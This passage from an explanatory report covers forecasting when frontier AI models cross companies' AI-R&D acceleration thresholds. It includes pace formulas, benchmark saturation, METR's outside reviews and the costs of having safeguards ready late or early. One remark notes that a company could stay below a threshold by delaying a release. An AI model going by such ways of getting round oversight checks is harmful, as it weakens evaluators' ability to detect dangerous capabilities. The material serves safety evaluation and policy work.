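### Thresholds defined by pace

One kind of threshold is itself about a trajectory. The three main companies all have a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research:

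- OpenAI's refers to a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.
- Anthropic's April 2026 policy refers to double the pace expected without significant help from AI.
- Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

Anterola and colleagues propose a common version, in which a model causes progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. This is closer to Anthropic's doubling than it looks, because both put the company a year ahead of the trend. Three months at five times the normal pace produces 15 months of progress, and a year at double the pace produces 24 months.

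To test for a crossing, they calculate a new model's pace:

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

C₂ and t₂ are the new model's capability score and release date. C₁ and t₁ are the score and date for an earlier frontier model from the same company, released at least three months before. The new model meets the threshold if r is at least five times the baseline pace, r₀. The table shows this calculation for Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

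| Comparison | Gain in points | Days | Points a year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the baseline) | 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |

Only the multiple of 2.7 follows the three-month rule, and both multiples are well below five. The scores are imprecise because Anterola and colleagues read them from a chart in Anthropic's system card. But misreading them by a point or two would not change the result, because Mythos Preview would have needed a gain of 30 points over Opus 4.5.

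The choice of baseline matters more. The current one comes from just two models, but the paper also allows an industry-wide baseline. Epoch found that the best non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year. Mythos Preview's pace was about seven times that, which would exceed the threshold. The two indexes aren't directly comparable, so this doesn't prove that the threshold was crossed, but it shows that the result could depend on the baseline.

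A company could also stay below the cutoff by delaying a release. A model that gained 30 points in 134 days would just reach the cutoff, but releasing it 30 days later would lower the multiple to about 4.1.

Extending a trend can never predict that a model will cross this kind of threshold, because a steady trend always continues at the baseline pace. Analogues could predict it only if the library contained similar accelerations, and the clearest one in AI, from September 2024, roughly doubled the pace.

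Even after scores jump, it is hard to tell whether the pace of progress has changed for good. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview reported that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the analysts placed the break in the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explored what would follow if METR's time horizon doubled every month from then on, but noted that the model might be an outlier. By September, Anthropic thought the jump had been a one-time event that raised the trend line without making it steeper.

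Two months later, METR reached a different conclusion in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

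The cause also matters, because these thresholds concern acceleration due to AI. In April, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, based partly on interviews whose details it kept confidential. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate in November that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old pace, and AI multiplied that by 1.6. This is below Anthropic's doubling, but the top of METR's interval would give 2.1.

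The date a threshold was crossed can remain in dispute. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed their early warning threshold in July. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the question. Without agreed crossing dates, forecasters can't score their forecasts or build a library of past crossings.

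### After a test is saturated

A low score on a well-chosen test can show that a model lacks an ability it needs to cross a threshold, but a full score shows only that the model passed and gives no upper bound on what it might be able to do.

Under the ECI formula, a benchmark score quickly stops setting an upper limit on a model's capability as it approaches 100%. On a benchmark as difficult and as steep as ARC-AGI, an expected score of 99% corresponds to a capability of about 167, and an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to about 178. Those 11 points equal more than nine months of progress at the recent pace, but on a test of 100 questions both models would usually get 99 or 100 right. A perfect score is also consistent with any higher capability.

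Anthropic had used tests of AI research ability to rule out dangerous abilities, but in 2026 Mythos Preview exceeded the top human thresholds on all of them. The company instead relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model, which didn't seem close to replacing them. It also surveyed 18 people, one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. In May, METR (2026) judged a staff survey cited in Anthropic's February risk report to be weak evidence of the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

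A harder test can make it possible again to rule out a capability from a low score. In Anthropic's CoBench, a model has to find the causes of problems that the company's engineers have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. If Anthropic is right about that threshold, a forecast of when models will reach 85% also gives the earliest likely date for full replacement. But nobody outside the company has the score history, and AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing everyone.

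*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether how a model solves easy questions predicts how well it does on harder ones. The researchers kept only questions that the three best models of the previous six months had all answered correctly. An AI judge then compared transcripts of correct answers from new models with those from older models of known ability. The researchers used these comparisons to estimate each new model's ability, then checked the estimates against its results on harder questions.

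Across 16 models, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. That baseline is weak because new models are usually better than old ones, and the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. Hiding the models' reasoning, as many companies do, made the error three to four times as large in every field except mathematics. In coding, the method still beat the baseline on all six closed models tested.

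The method failed badly on the first reasoning models. In mathematics, its average squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models from early 2025, all of which it underestimated, and 0.24 for three other models from the same period. None of the older models in the comparison worked the same way as the reasoning models, and analogue forecasts fail for the same reason when a new series follows a different rule from the earlier ones. The method also measures only existing models, so a forecaster could use it to extend a saturated score history but would still have to predict future scores.

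### The costs of being late and early

If the forecast date is too late, a model may cross the threshold before its safeguards are ready. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's score on its cyber index came about seven months earlier than the trend since early 2025 predicted. If the forecast date is too early, a company spends money on safeguards before it needs them, and may restrict useful work or trust later warnings less.

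These costs determine which date to prepare for. Suppose each month without safeguards after the crossing costs l, and each month that safeguards are ready too soon costs e. If T is the unknown crossing date, the readiness date R with the lowest expected cost satisfies

P(T < R) = e / (e + l)

The median date is the right choice only if being a month late is as bad as being a month early. If being late is nine times as bad, safeguards should be ready when the forecast chance that the threshold has already been crossed reaches 10%.

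Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model crosses the threshold within six months and a 50% chance within 18, and the safeguards take nine months to build. A company that planned for the median would start in nine months and have a 50% chance of finishing the safeguards late. A company that planned for the 10% date should have started three months ago, and moving the median to 24 months would not change that if the 10% date stayed the same.

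Companies already act before they are sure. Anthropic applied its lower biological threshold to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out a crossing.

A small library is least informative about early dates. With five equally weighted analogues, the estimated probability moves in steps of 20 percentage points, so the forecaster can't identify the date by which the chance of crossing is 10%. If none of the five rose fast enough to cross within six months, the true chance of crossing by then could still be as high as 45% (the upper end of a 95% confidence limit). With 20 independent analogues, it could be as high as 14%. Libraries also tend to leave out benchmarks that one model solved in a single step, which are the cases most relevant to an early crossing.

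### Using analogues as an early warning

Analogues can still be useful as a warning, because a library may contain a few benchmarks whose scores looked ordinary and then rose sharply. Outsiders can run the search on public scores, even when a company keeps its internal evidence secret.

Forecasters can also raise an alarm when a new model's scores rise above all the later scores of its analogues, much as the Celerity team found a fault by comparing a large training run with a smaller one. Some alarms will be false, because a new series that behaves like 20 independent analogues still has a one-in-21 chance of ending up above all of them. Someone who checked ten benchmarks every quarter would expect about one false alarm every two quarters. That rate is tolerable if an alarm only leads to further tests of the model, but not if it automatically halts development.

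An analogue forecast that gives no warning is much weaker evidence than one that does. Scores may look ordinary because the test is saturated or misses the relevant ability, or because the most capable model hasn't been released. A company could reasonably run its safety tests earlier because of an analogue forecast, but it shouldn't use one to justify postponing them.
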